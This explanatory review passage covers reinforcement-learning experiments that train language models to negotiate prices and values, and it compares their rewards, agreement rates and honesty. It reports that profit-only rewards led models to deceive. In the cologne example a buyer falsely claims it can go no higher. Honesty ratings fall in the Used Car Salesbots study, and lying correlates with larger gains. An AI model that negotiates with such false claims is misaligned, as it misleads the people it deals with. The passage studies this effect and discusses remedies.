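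In each iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and GRPO compared the eight results for the same product. Training used no imitation stage or KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe four phases.

1. In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer discovered that lower prices earn more. It had been opening close to its budget, and its first offers now dropped steeply.
2. In iterations 12 to 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. A few very good deals kept the average reward level.
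3. In iterations 20 to 30, it opened a little higher, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal recovered.
4. In iterations 30 to 60, first offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

GRPO's comparison helps explain how the deadlock ended. Suppose seven of eight negotiations fail and one ends with a reward of 0.5. The successful one gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training quickly makes the moves that closed the deal more likely.

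One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of \$70. The buyer had a budget of \$56, and the seller had paid \$23.24. The untrained buyer offered \$50, then revealed its limit by saying "I'll offer \$56—my max budget", and paid \$56 for a reward of 0. The trained buyer offered \$10, \$25 and finally \$30, which the seller accepted, for a reward of $(56-30)/32.76\approx0.79$.

The next table compares the trained buyer with larger models that were given only instructions. All of them negotiated with the seller used in training. The reward column includes failed negotiations, while the last column covers only completed deals.

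| Buyer | Parameters | Reward | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92.0% | 84% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | not published | 0.40 | 91.8% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91.2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 671 billion | 0.32 | 91.8% | 33% |

The trained buyer earned more than twice the reward of Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.9 times that of GPT-5.4. But it had trained on thousands of negotiations with the same seller, which the other models had never encountered.

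A test with GPT-5.4 as the seller is fairer. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, still more than double the 0.18 of the next best buyer, GPT-5.4 itself. Hard bargaining lost the trained buyer some deals, however, and its agreement rate dropped to 75.0%, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would be the better buyer only if each failed deal cost the buyer more than about 1.4 times the whole surplus. Results were similar against a seller that pleaded desperately for a better price. The trained buyer earned 0.70 and closed 76.6% of deals, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.38 and closed 89.3%.

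Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion". Their evidence is indirect, because they did not test the same offers without the buyer's accompanying words. In the cologne example, the seller answered the \$10 offer by naming \$30 as its minimum, and the buyer paid \$30. The low opening offer may have affected the price more than the buyer's persuasion did.

No people took part, and nobody measured false statements. In the cologne transcript, the buyer had \$26 of its budget left when it falsely wrote, "I can go no higher." As in the books game, the reward doesn't penalise such a statement.

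### Holding out and closing deals

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite tendency when they trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Buyer and seller negotiated for up to ten rounds and made binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned only in a message didn't count. In about 35% of the scenarios, no price suited both sides.

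The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained with GRPO against a fixed partner, GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter seller's results at each stage, in scenarios where a deal could benefit both sides. The last column is the product of the other two. The range for the middle stage covers sellers' average shares for cheap and expensive items.

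| Seller, against GPT-4.1 | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 25–34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

After imitation training, the seller got much better prices but closed half as many deals, and it earned less over all negotiations than before. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up, but the seller no longer got the better prices. Against o3-mini, a model it had not practised with, its agreement rate also fell from 94.5% to 41.0% after imitation, then rose to 95.5% after reinforcement learning.

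Bergemann and colleagues attribute this push towards closing to the reward, which combined the share of the surplus, worth up to 1 point, with up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers. Any profitable deal earned some of the surplus points, while walking away and accepting a loss both earned none, so the reward didn't teach the model to refuse bad deals. In scenarios with no acceptable price, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The larger seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

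For the larger seller, closing more deals was the better policy under this reward. The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain. Imitation raised its share per deal against GPT-4.1 from 22.4% to 40.8% and its agreement rate from 53.5% to 69.8%, so it earned about 28% of the surplus over all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal fell to 20.4%. Even if every negotiation had ended in a deal, it would have earned less of the surplus than before, and surplus was the main thing the reward measured.

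A reward of zero for walking away can't be the whole cause, since Liu and colleagues' buyer had the same zero and became a hard bargainer. The partner may have mattered, because GPT-4.1 probably conceded less easily than an untrained copy of Qwen3. The treatment of long negotiations may also have mattered, because a conversation that outgrew the model's memory limit got a total reward of zero, which favours settling early. The two projects differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

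A seller can demand high prices and still close most deals. In 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models, Bergemann and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was the best seller. It opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions, reaching agreement in 95.6% of its negotiations and keeping 77% of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but had the lowest agreement rate, 86.4%. These tests and the training experiments involved no people, and the researchers did not measure false statements.

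### A reward for reaching agreement

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model argue about values instead of prices. It gives them a moral dilemma and opposing characters. In one case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison, and one copy argues for confidentiality while the other argues for justice. Only one copy learns, while the other is a frozen copy of the current model.

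The copies have up to seven turns to agree on a plan, and a second language model judges whether they have agreed. If they haven't, the reward is 0. If they have, the learning copy writes up the plan and the second model scores it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a blend of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Training changes the probability of what the learning copy said during the discussion, so the reward shapes how it negotiates instead of how it writes up the plan.

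Agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the copies needed 1.9 turns on average instead of 2.3. Another language model compared the final plans with the untrained model's and preferred the trained model's handling of the conflict in 63% of the comparisons it decided consistently. A model trained for the same value without a partner won only 42% of such comparisons against the untrained model, which suggests that practice in discussion contributed to the improvement.

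This reward doesn't measure how far the plan serves each character's aim, whereas Chawla and colleagues' fairness reward counted what each side received. A copy that gives in at once can therefore earn the full reward if the plan reads well. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

The judges also make errors. In the therapist's case, the judge criticised the untrained model for promising to ensure that the prisoner would be cleared, but preferred the trained model's plan, which also states that it "ensures" this. No people took part or rated the plans, and the study did not measure false statements.

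### How a reward for profit affects honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tests honesty most directly. A buyer and a seller bargain over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A deal that benefits both sides is always possible. Sometimes only one side knows both price limits, and the other knows just the range in which its opponent's limit lies.

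GPT-5.2 read each conversation and the true limits, then rated honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true statement 1, and withholding information without lying 2. Five current models without any bargaining training averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than their opponent. Despite this dishonesty, the side that knew less usually got more of the surplus, largely because it opened with bolder offers.

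The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with its share of the surplus as the only reward. When only the buyer learned, the price moved in the buyer's favour by 0.45 of the surplus, and the buyer's honesty rating fell by 0.35 points. When only the seller learned, the price moved in the seller's favour by 0.35 or 0.47 of the surplus, depending on the training rule, and the seller's honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points. In the more extreme version, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Honesty fell even though training included a KL penalty throughout.

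Joint training, in which one network learned both roles, led to prices that favoured the seller. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal than before training, and as a result the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available surplus. The seller's honesty also fell by 0.24 to 0.43 points when neither side knew the other's limit.

To test how much the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had the agents exchange only prices. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept its high prices, but its agreement rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. In one example from joint training, the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, and only the prices were more extreme. Some of the drop in rated honesty may therefore reflect aggressive prices rather than false statements.

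The study involved no human negotiators and trained only one small model. A second judge model ranked the experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2, but the two often disagreed about what counted as misleading and what counted as lying. The only human check was one researcher's review of 20 conversations. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

These results are compatible with the fall in false messages that Liao and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 played so poorly at first that most of its inconsistencies were probably mistakes, which made it lose deals. A model that already plays competently has fewer mistakes to remove, so rewarding it for profit affects its tactics more.

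Two other studies suggest which tactics work. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models learned to concede more selectively, and after reinforcement learning 13.3% of their messages in a Craigslist game contained phrases such as "final offer" or "firm limit". Such a phrase is false if the speaker would go further, as Liu and colleagues' buyer could have. *PieArena* (2026) reports that models that lied more often than their opponents also got a slightly larger share of the gains from a deal, about 2 percentage points more for a typical difference in lying. This is only a correlation, and it excludes failed negotiations, so it can't show whether lies drove partners away.

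Developers could avoid the incentive by not letting the language model set prices. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) use a fixed formula to decide each offer to a haulage company, and a language model only puts it into words. In simulations, this saved about as much money and reached agreement about as often as a 20-billion-parameter model that bargained freely. Developers who want the model to learn its own strategy could instead include honesty in the reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2022 project that did this with a hand-written detector of false statements, but none of the four 2026 training experiments described in detail here does so.
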